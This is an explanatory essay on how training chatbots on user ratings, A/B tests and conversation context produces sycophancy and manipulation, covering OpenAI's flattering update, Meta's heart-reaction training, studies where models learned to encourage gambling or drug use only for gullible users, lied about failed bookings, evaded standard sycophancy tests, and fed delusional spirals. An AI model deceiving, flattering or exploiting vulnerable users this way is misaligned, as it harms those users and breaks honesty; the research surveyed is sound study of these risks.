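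How much the clicks contributed is uncertain. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and it hasn't published the shares or retrained the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappears. According to the Times, the teams that examined HH attributed the problem to putting too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's first statement, on April 29, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an ordinary part of its training, while the May account says the update introduced an additional signal based on them. GG was already sycophantic before HH, so the April signal can't fully explain the problem. Earlier training on side-by-side choices plausibly contributed.

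In May OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. It also said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

### Choosing releases by A/B test

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, HH's reward signals did not include return visits. But the A/B test acted as a second optimizer on top of training, because return visits were among the results that made HH stand out and could therefore influence which weights everyone received.

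This process works somewhat like natural selection. Engineers change a model for many reasons, and most changes have side effects. If a company keeps the versions that bring people back and drops the others, the side effects that bring people back accumulate, whether or not anybody intended them. Some will be good for users, since people return to a chatbot that answers correctly. Others may not be, since a chatbot could also bring people back by agreeing with them, by encouraging them to treat it as a friend, or by confidently making up an answer when it doesn't have one, so that they don't try a competitor.

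This selection is stronger when a company compares more versions and when a trait correlates more closely with return visits. Suppose a company tests five versions whose return rates follow a bell curve. The highest return rate of the five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If flattery and return rates have a correlation of 0.3 across versions, the winner will also be about 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than average. Five such rounds, each starting from the previous winner and with the same spread of versions, would increase flattery by about 1.7 standard deviations. Random noise in the measured return rates would make the shift smaller.

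A/B testing is a weak influence compared with training. A decision to release or withhold one update carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among five versions carries at most 2.3 bits, while training uses scores for huge numbers of replies. A/B tests alone would therefore need many rounds to produce a behavior as specific as talking a lonely user out of logging off, and they probably played only a small part in shaping the chatbots of 2025.

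In April 2025, however, training had already produced a flattering model before the A/B test, and the test results gave OpenAI a reason to release it despite its own testers' doubts. A/B testing can do a lot of damage even when it selects only weakly, if one of the models being compared is already bad.

The higher return rate doesn't prove that people came back for the flattery, because an A/B test compares whole versions and HH differed from the others in several ways. To isolate the flattery, OpenAI would have had to test two models that differed in little else. Companies can now run more of these experiments. OpenAI bought Statsig, a maker of A/B testing software, in September 2025 and put its founder in charge of engineering for ChatGPT.

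### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta has published much more detail than OpenAI about the effects of training a chatbot on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a user is to give a reply a heart.

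They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to engagement. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up clicks. The analysis adjusted for first-day use, but it can't show that hearts, or the replies that earned them, made anyone come back. People who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and keep using the chatbot.

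The team then trained three versions of a Llama model, all with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The baseline had no heart signal, the moderate version gave it a weight of 0.1 (9 percent of the total), and the aggressive version gave it 0.3 (23 percent). In a live A/B test, the moderate version earned 9.7 percent more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version earned 28 percent more. Even the larger increase was small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The moderate version's result is also uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from just under 1 percent to about 19 percent, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can send dozens.

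The side effects are clearer. The average helpfulness score fell by about 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one, and both broke safety rules slightly more often on test prompts. Each signal scored replies to its own set of prompts, so hearts and helpfulness were never traded off within the same reply, unlike candour and flattery in the worked example. Helpfulness still fell because all the signals adjusted the same weights. The replies also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship.

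The aggressive version also started saying goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart to a friendly farewell, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7 percent in the baseline to 2.0 percent in the moderate version and 2.8 percent in the aggressive one. When one user typed gibberish, the model answered with repeated farewells. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the signal.

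These goodbyes are good evidence that training for approval differs from training for engagement. Meta picked a signal that correlated with return visits, but the model it trained kept ending conversations, which a system trained to hold people's attention would be unlikely to do. Training made the model do more of whatever earned hearts, and some of that was bad for engagement.

Return visits are harder to train on. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be difficult to predict from individual replies, and they list training on retention as future work. A user who comes back may be reacting to any of the chatbot's earlier replies, or to none of them. Until someone solves that problem, a company that wants more return visits can more easily select for them when choosing which version to release, because it only has to count who came back.

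The heart predictor can also help a company choose which version of a chatbot to release. Across ten chatbot versions that Meta had not trained for hearts, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts later measured in live tests. A company could use such a predictor to screen far more versions than it could test on real users, which would make selection stronger. Han and colleagues recommend combining it with checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, since on its own it mostly rewards a positive tone.

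An A/B test is a much weaker form of selection than the training itself. The training took about 10,000 steps with 128 prompts each, and for each prompt the software chose the best of four replies. That is roughly 1.3 million choices, while A/B testing makes one per release.

### What companies say they aim for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI writes, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users get done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a useful product.

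Return visits are also a form of engagement, and HH is a problem for OpenAI's reasoning. People came back to HH more often, but OpenAI decided within days that it was the worse model. Users may return more often because a model is useful or because it flatters them, and the return rate alone isn't enough to determine which.

OpenAI also proposed giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might help, since someone who quits a job for a bad business idea will eventually regret the encouragement. But if the company measures satisfaction by whether people are still using ChatGPT months later, the chatbot could score well by making them more dependent on it, as a feed trained for long-run engagement can. OpenAI has not said how it measures long-term satisfaction.

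Internal messages from late 2025 show how much usage mattered to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in December Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave the top spot on LM Arena as an example. OpenAI told the Journal that it had changed its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful and that it balances feedback with expert review. A target for daily users makes it harder for managers to reject a version that users like, but it doesn't reveal what the reward signals contain, since a company could also meet the target with a faster app or a better image generator.

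OpenAI's statements from 2026 keep the same distinction between time and return visits. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI states that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, it reports record numbers of daily and weekly users as a sign of growth, which is compatible with not optimizing for time spent.

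In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic argues that ads would encourage it to increase the time people spend with Claude and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It has decided against ads for this reason. Subscriptions weaken the incentive because an extra hour of use brings in no extra money, but they don't remove it, since customers who stop using a chatbot tend to cancel. The statement covers Anthropic's business model and gives no details of how the company uses ratings or return rates when it trains and releases Claude.

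The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports, citing two people, that Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. It tracks how long people talk with Grok. OpenAI, by contrast, rejects time spent as a measure. The report doesn't establish whether xAI trained Grok on "user active seconds" or used it only to judge the product.

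User feedback still influences OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now set the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm themselves. This gives a warm chatbot to people who want one without making it warmer for everybody, as long as training for the warm setting doesn't spread the way the goblins did.

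Sycophancy has fallen since GPT-4o. OpenAI says GPT-5 cut it by more than two thirds (Digital Trends, *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*). The nonprofit lab Transluce found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI changed its reward signals, its tests and its models' design over the same period, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change.

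## How training on everyone can produce behaviour aimed at a few

Training on ratings and A/B testing both favour a higher average score across users, but a chatbot can achieve one without treating everyone alike. The context often contains clues about who is writing. If different kinds of users reward different replies, a model that can tell them apart will score higher on average by giving each kind the replies it rates best.

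### The sum with 2 percent of users

A user is gameable if a chatbot can get good ratings from them by harmful means, such as telling a gambler to keep betting. Suppose 2 percent of users are gameable, and on average they rate honest replies 0.3 and harmful replies 1.0. Everyone else rates honest replies 0.8 and harmful replies 0 on average.

| Policy | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
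| Honest with everyone | 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.8 | 0.790 |
| Harmful with everyone | 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 0 | 0.020 |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 0.8 | 0.804 |

The best-scoring policy harms only the 2 percent of users who are gameable. Its lead is only 0.014 because it comes entirely from those users' conversations, in each of which the harmful reply scores 0.7 higher than the honest one. If the model can tell the contexts apart, training can make harmful replies common in those conversations without making them common elsewhere. With fewer gameable users, the model would have fewer examples to learn from, but the same policy would still score best.

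In practice the model can rarely be certain who is writing. If the context implies a probability p that the user is gameable, a harmful reply earns p on average and an honest one earns 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p). The harmful reply earns more when p exceeds 8/15, or about 53 percent. If 2 percent of users are gameable, p is 2 percent without any clues, and the model earns most by replying honestly to everyone. A clue must be 56 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise p to 53 percent. If half of all users are gameable, a clue that is about 1.14 times as common is enough.

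### Four simulated settings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces such a policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and other language models played the users and predicted how the users would rate each reply from 1 to 10.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
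|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drug use or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | The chatbot's booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Action-advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
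| Political-questions | A user asks a loaded political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's views |

In each round of training, the current model held a batch of conversations, and the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like the first group more probable and replies like the second less so, and the updated model held the next batch. KTO suits thumbs-up data because it needs only a good or bad label for each reply, not a comparison between two. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, also became much more harmful.

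At first every simulated user was gameable, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then mixed gameable and other users in therapy-talk. Each user's context included notes, as if from earlier chats, about their job, history and character. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The simulated ratings differed accordingly. A gameable overspender wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending, while other overspenders wanted it to advise against spending.

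When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model still encouraged those users' habits nearly as reliably as when they made up a larger share, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers changed the character notes but kept the user's situation almost the same, the advice changed too. Training had produced the policy in the last row of the first table.

### What ordinary tests missed

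Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for instance, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. After training in which 2 percent of users were gameable, the scores were the same as before. Nothing in a quiz question indicates that the user is gullible, so the test did not include the contexts in which the model's behaviour had changed.

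Reading real conversations would work better. A random sample of 100 would include at least one gameable user 87 percent of the time, but a reviewer would have to take one or two bad replies seriously among nearly a hundred good ones. An A/B test on ratings would lead a company to release the wrong model, since the targeting model averages 0.804 in the worked example and the honest one 0.790.

Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Attackers normally plant backdoors by tampering with training data, but here user ratings created one that nobody had planned, and the trigger was a description of a vulnerable person. The researchers add that users could create such triggers, deliberately or by accident, if their ratings teach the model to behave differently towards people with their profile. The comparison explains why general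 tests fail, but it makes detection sound a little too hard. A tester who suspects this problem can write to the chatbot as a gullible user, whereas an attacker's trigger can be a meaningless string of characters.

### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two remedies during training. The first was to mix in standard safety data, which shows the model good and bad replies to risky requests. Even when this data made up three quarters of the total, harm in therapy-talk fell very little. Scores on the public tests improved, however, so a developer relying on those tests would have believed the remedy had worked.

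The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a long list of principles and one that graded harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking-assistance setting, filtering stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter mostly did not flag as harmful.

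In therapy-talk, the model could still learn to produce harmful conversations even though the filter recognized most of them. The conversations that passed were mild, but the slightly more encouraging replies among them presumably still got better ratings. Training can then make the model's replies much more encouraging than any the filter would have let through.

### Reasoning that justified the harm

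Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained with 10 percent gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying, in a scratchpad hidden from the user. One simulated user was a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine and feared losing his job through exhaustion. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that a small dose would help him keep working and told him to take it. When the notes described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the model supported staying off the drug in both its reasoning and its reply.

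The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. In the most extreme test, the context stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this user painfully. The model still recommended it in 19 of 20 replies, in one case on the grounds that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The researchers call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do. Training used no scratchpad and rewarded only the replies, but the reasoning changed too.

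Some of the model's reasoning was more calculating, such as its mention of validating the restaurant owner's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". The reward was the predicted rating of a single reply, though, and did not depend on return visits. The researchers' prompt also pressed the model to ask repeatedly why it had each goal, because milder prompts produced vague answers. Such a prompt can elicit motives that had no influence on the reply. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. The switch in advice when only the character notes change is much better evidence of targeting.

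### How much depends on the simulation

The researchers wrote the gameable users' tastes into the rating prompts, so the study can't show how many real people have such tastes. They reply that a small minority would be enough, and they cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating them. The first reply is sound on numbers, but it also matters that real users give noisier ratings than simulated ones and that few come with a description identifying them as gullible.

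Williams and colleagues tested whether their results depended on those notes. In one control, the only difference between the groups was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, perhaps because that description makes a safety-trained model more careful. In other controls without the notes, the model quickly learned to target gameable users when they wrote in an obviously different way. When the differences were subtle, it struggled if it gave only one reply but succeeded if it gave two.

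These controls rule out the explanation that the word "gullible" itself prompted the behaviour. But half the users in them were gameable, and at that share training rewards acting on even a weak clue. The controls therefore don't show that a model would learn to use equally weak clues if only 2 percent of users were gameable.

Some of the settings are also contrived. The booking tool always failed, and the chatbot's instructions stated that users couldn't see its errors, which comes close to suggesting the lie. In action-advice, users who did the harmful thing enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The researchers concede that this is unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does.

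All the main results come from conversations in which the model replied once or twice. The team tried training over as many as ten turns, but it became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They expect better methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective, which is plausible, but their experiments don't support it yet.

### Later experiments

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) came closest to a replication in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with up to 14 billion weights in three of the four settings, leaving out booking-assistance, and made half the users gameable. Their training method compares five replies to the same message, so a model can learn a harmful reply only if it already produces one occasionally. Williams and colleagues instead used KTO on the extremes from a large pool of conversations,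 which can reinforce even a rare harmful reply.

Targeting appeared again, but not in every model. In therapy-talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between model size and the gap in harm between gameable and other users. In action-advice and political-questions, larger models exploited gameable users more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference to the chatbot's role and the clues it had about the user. Larger models became more cautious when their instructions cast them as a therapist and stated that the user was vulnerable, but they were also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone. Two mid-sized models without safety training exploited therapy-talk users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so the protection came from safety training, not size alone.

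The study also found that a reply could please gameable users harmlessly, for example by asking them questions. Such replies weaken the incentive to target these users in the worked example. If a warm, honest reply earned 0.95 from gameable users instead of 0.3, targeting them would raise the average by only 0.001.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) trains chatbots on user satisfaction and compares what happens when user types are visible to the model and when they are hidden. When they are visible, the targeting appears again. When the model can't see which users want validation, as is usual in training for empathy, it becomes more likely to endorse what any user has done. Hiding users' traits can therefore replace targeted harm with a milder harm to everybody. Training with paid raters is similar, because the model usually has no information about the rater who will score its reply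 and so can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general.

Models can exploit a vulnerability without special training on ratings. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models hidden instructions to promote an option they would not normally recommend. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the model always recommended the refund, but with it, the model cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher. Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money trouble in this way, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever promoted the company's option. The goal here came from the context, but the result makes an explanation based on training more plausible, because a model that can already use what people disclose needs only a reward for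 doing so.

### Evidence from real users

The best evidence that real users sometimes reward harmful replies comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and about one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

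The ratings also depended on whether users noticed the harm. They were above average when people had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them, but well below average when people had, for example, sent a message the chatbot wrote for them, which many regretted doing. Training on such ratings would encourage the first kind of harm and discourage the second.

Sharma and colleagues can't tell how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate replies may not be typical users. Their study suggests that a company can keep much of this bias out of training. On 360 invented prompts designed to invite harmful replies, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reduce such replies, but it increased them little, if at all.

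Companies that train chatbots on real users' ratings have published little about which users are affected. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on users' heart reactions, gave their reward model up to ten turns of conversation. This was enough for it to score the same reply differently for different people, but the researchers did not compare susceptible users with others. The model also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users seldom reward them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how one team improves chatbots already in public use, reports that models predicting thumbs-up relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. After a failed experiment, the team stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate replies. No public study appears to have trained a chatbot on real users'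 ratings and then checked whether it singled out gameable users.

### A learned rule at work in a conversation

In another version of therapy-talk, gameable and other users opened with identical messages, and the model had no notes about them. It could tell them apart only by what they wrote next. After training, 75 percent of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20 percent of conversations with other users.

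In one such transcript, the chatbot responds to what the user has just revealed. This is within-conversation adaptation, but the model learned how to respond from the ratings of many other users. A chatbot trained on a reward averaged over everyone can therefore still tailor a harmful reply to one person, and evidence that it did so doesn't rule out training as a cause. Targeting doesn't require separate weights for each user, though they could make the fit even closer.

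The other users in the training data can determine how the model treats an ambiguous message. Suppose gameable users are twice as likely as others to write a certain sentence. If half the users in training were gameable, the sentence raises the probability that its writer is gameable to 67 percent, and the harmful reply scores best under the ratings in the worked example. If 2 percent were gameable, the sentence raises that probability to only 4 percent and should get an honest reply.

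## What changes during a conversation while the weights stay fixed

A chatbot's replies can change a great deal within an hour even though nobody retrains it. The policy π_θ stays the same, but every message from the user and every reply from the model makes the context longer. After the user's second message, the software draws the next reply from

π_θ(reply 2 | instructions, message 1, reply 1, message 2)

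Reply 1 was partly a matter of chance, but from now on it is a fixed part of the input.

In the earlier example, the model praised a bad business plan 20 percent of the time in a fresh chat. Suppose that later in the chat it praises the plan 70 percent of the time if its previous reply did, and 10 percent of the time if its previous reply was candid. Two users could then send identical messages and have very different conversations because of one randomly sampled early reply. Over a long chat, about a quarter of the replies would praise the plan, not much more than in a fresh chat. But the praise would come in runs averaging 3.3 replies, compared with 1.3 if each reply were sampled independently at the same overall rate. A test that measures only the average rate would miss these longer runs.

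### Mirroring, accepted premises and feedback

Three processes can make replies drift. One is mirroring, in which the replies take on the user's tone or views. Someone who uses a lot of exclamation marks gets a livelier answer, and someone who sounds conservative may get a conservative explanation of tax policy. Mirroring depends mostly on the user's recent messages, so it can fade quickly when the user calms down.

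A model can also build on premises already accepted in the conversation. This is a large part of what makes chatbots useful, since a vegetarian doesn't want to restate their diet before every recipe. But the context doesn't show which statements anyone has checked. The model's earlier guess appears in the same form as a fact, and later replies can rely on it even after the user has lost interest in it.

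Finally, a model can use the user's reactions as feedback toward some goal, doing more of what worked. The goal may be harmless, as when a tutoring program gives a new explanation because the last one confused the student. Only this process resembles optimization, because later replies depend on how well earlier ones served the goal. If the user's reactions were reversed, the model's tactics should reverse as well.

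The weights determine how strongly a model does any of this. Training on many users' ratings can shape all three, for example by teaching the model to single out users whose ratings are easy to game.

### A mistaken idea in five turns

Suppose a gardener waters four seedlings, two of them with water that has stood on a magnet, and those two grow tallest. This would happen by chance one time in six even if magnets did nothing. She asks a chatbot why magnets help plants. Its reply leaves out the possibility of chance and guesses that magnetism may change how water molecules cluster. The conversation now contains her observation, her assumption that magnets help, and a mechanism from the model that she hadn't thought of.

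In her second message, she drops the "may", stating her guess as fact, and asks what to call her discovery. The model replies in the same excited tone and suggests "the root-charge effect".

In her third message she wonders whether she is fooling herself, which is the best opportunity to stop. The model instead reassures her that the clustering of water molecules supports her result, now using its own guess from the first turn as evidence.

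She then reports that a neighbour tried the same thing with twenty seedlings and saw no difference, which is much better evidence than her own. The model suggests that the neighbour's magnet was too weak, an excuse that makes the idea harder to disprove. In the fifth message she says she will spend $3,000 on magnets and sell kits, and the model writes her a business plan.

The evidence against the idea is stronger at the end of the conversation than at the start, yet the idea is treated as established. Mirroring is enough to explain the excitement in the second turn, and premises already accepted explain the third and fourth. The model need not have worked out from her reactions what would please her or keep her talking. But a model pursuing her approval could have written the same five replies, so the transcript alone can't rule that out.

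### Advice after two weeks of conversation

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence on how a real user's context changes a model's replies. For two weeks, 38 students from 11 American colleges used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini as they normally would. Each student had a single continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens.

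The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, such as whether the writer had been wrong not to react more enthusiastically to something. They adapted these from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5 percent of a sample. Each model answered with no context, after a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student that software had extracted from the conversation.

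| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

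GPT 5.1 did not become more sycophantic with either kind of context, so a long history doesn't inevitably make a model more sycophantic. Llama's increase is less certain than it looks, because 38 percent of the students' conversations were excluded after Llama responded to them with gibberish.

The memory profiles had the largest effects, even though they contained far less text than the conversations. But the profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which the conversations lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about the user from the effect of being told to use that knowledge. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction may matter more. In the two models they checked, how accurately the model could describe a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it sided with the student.

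Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length, which contained no personal details, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The models can't have been mirroring the student or responding to the student's reactions in this test. A long stretch of obliging answers may make another one more likely, or instructions and training may have less influence as the context fills up.

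Political views gave a different result. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained possible government policies with and without the student's conversation as context, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Context alone made no significant difference. The match improved only when the model could infer the student's politics from the conversation, as expected if the model was mirroring their views. Ratings were only a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model inferred the student's views very accurately than when it couldn't infer them.

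In each test, the researchers gave the model a single request after the student's conversation had ended. The results therefore show only how a finished conversation affects the next reply, and can't show whether a model adjusts its tactics as a user reacts.

### Learning from rewards in the context

Researchers have tested directly whether a model with fixed weights can improve by reading scores for its earlier attempts. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) described a process in which the model produces an answer, receives a reward, and uses it to try to improve the next answer, all within the context. The strongest results come from Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*. They gave GPT-4.1 puzzles that required combining four numbers to make 24. After each attempt, a second copy of the model rated the steps from 0 to 3, and the software added the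 attempt and its ratings to the context for the next one. They alternately prompted the model for something new and for the best answer that the earlier attempts suggested.

GPT-4.1 solved 90 percent of the puzzles within 50 attempts, compared with 49 percent when it gave 50 independent answers and any correct one counted. Performance fell when Song and colleagues removed the rewards, and asking for new answers without showing any rewards worked much worse. The rewards therefore seemed to matter, in addition to the practice.

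Kwon, Koh and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026). They had models write short programs, or carry out science experiments in a text game, with their past attempts and scores in the context. Then they reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts appeared best. Qwen-3.5-9B, the model they used for this test, improved almost as much as before. Using random scores or no scores also made little difference.

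In a second test, six models each tried 60 programming problems after reading a fixed set of earlier attempts. Of the 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over answering without any context. Another 133 improved, but did at least as well when the attempts had false scores. Only 14 showed an improvement that depended on the true scores. The models mainly imitated the earlier attempts. Showing Qwen its earlier programs raised the share of new programs that matched one of them from 16 to 34 percent, and the share matching the worst program rose more than the share matching the best, even with no scores attached.

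The two teams used different models, tasks and instructions, so both could be right about what they tested. Perhaps GPT-4.1 can use rewards in a way that smaller models can't, although Kwon and colleagues included GPT-5-mini and found little sign of this. For ordinary conversations, their result suggests that the model's behavior changes because of premises already accepted in the conversation rather than because of feedback. If having a flattering reply in the context is enough to make more flattery likely, a user who reacts coolly to it may still get more.

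A model with fixed weights can also over-optimize a stated objective. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 as both the author and the judge of college application essays. For five rounds, the judge scored an essay against a written rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. The judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. Another copy of the judge, which hadn't read the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the humans'. So the problem came from the history that author and judge shared, as it did with the gardener and her chatbot. The problem was smaller with GPT-4.

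None of these experiments used engagement as the reward. The models received test results, puzzle ratings and essay grades, usually with a clear label and an instruction to improve. A chat user's reactions are vaguer, and a user who closes the app sends no message, so the most important sign of lost engagement never enters that conversation's context.

### Delusional spirals as a two-sided loop

After weeks of chatbot use, some people have become convinced that they had made a great mathematical discovery or woken a conscious machine. Researchers call this a delusional spiral. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) examined whether this requires a gullible user by building a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from what she reads.

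The simulated user starts out undecided between two claims, for example that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous. In each round she voices one of them, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The simulated chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60 percent of the time. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. She believes the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favor of the claim it supports. Once she has heard twelve more reports for the false claim than for the true one, she is more than 99 percent sure that the false claim is true.

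Simulated users hardly ever became at least 99 percent sure of the false claim in 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. The rate was already significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. A user's early opinion attracts support, which makes her more likely to voice it again and attract more support. Restricting the chatbot to true reports helped, but it could still mislead by choosing which ones to give. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped, but even both remedies together did not eliminate the problem.

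This simulated chatbot only validates the user's latest message. It isn't trying to lead her to a particular belief or prolong the conversation, so a spiral can happen without feedback toward a goal. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens to real people, because the simulated user has no friends to ask and nothing else to read.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed chats, mostly with GPT-4o, donated by 19 people who reported psychological harm. Software classified 391,562 messages and labeled more than 70 percent of the chatbot's as sycophantic in some way, for example because they attributed grand significance to the user's ideas. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more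 than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, but it's unclear whether romance prolongs conversations or people settling in for a long conversation are more romantic.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used chats from 19 people, most of them apparently the same people, to estimate who was influencing whom. Their statistical model uses all the earlier messages that endorsed a delusion to predict whether a given message will too. Each earlier message has an effect that fades over time, and the effects of messages in quick succession add up. The effects below are in log-odds, a scale on which an effect of 1.1 roughly triples the odds that a message endorses a delusion.

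| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated push |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the same user's later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot, which corresponds to mirroring, was strong but brief. Only about a fifth of it remained after one more turn, compared with three quarters of the chatbot's influence on its own replies. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest overall, so the transcripts look more like the third and fourth turns of the gardener's conversation than the second. The statistical model fitted the data significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

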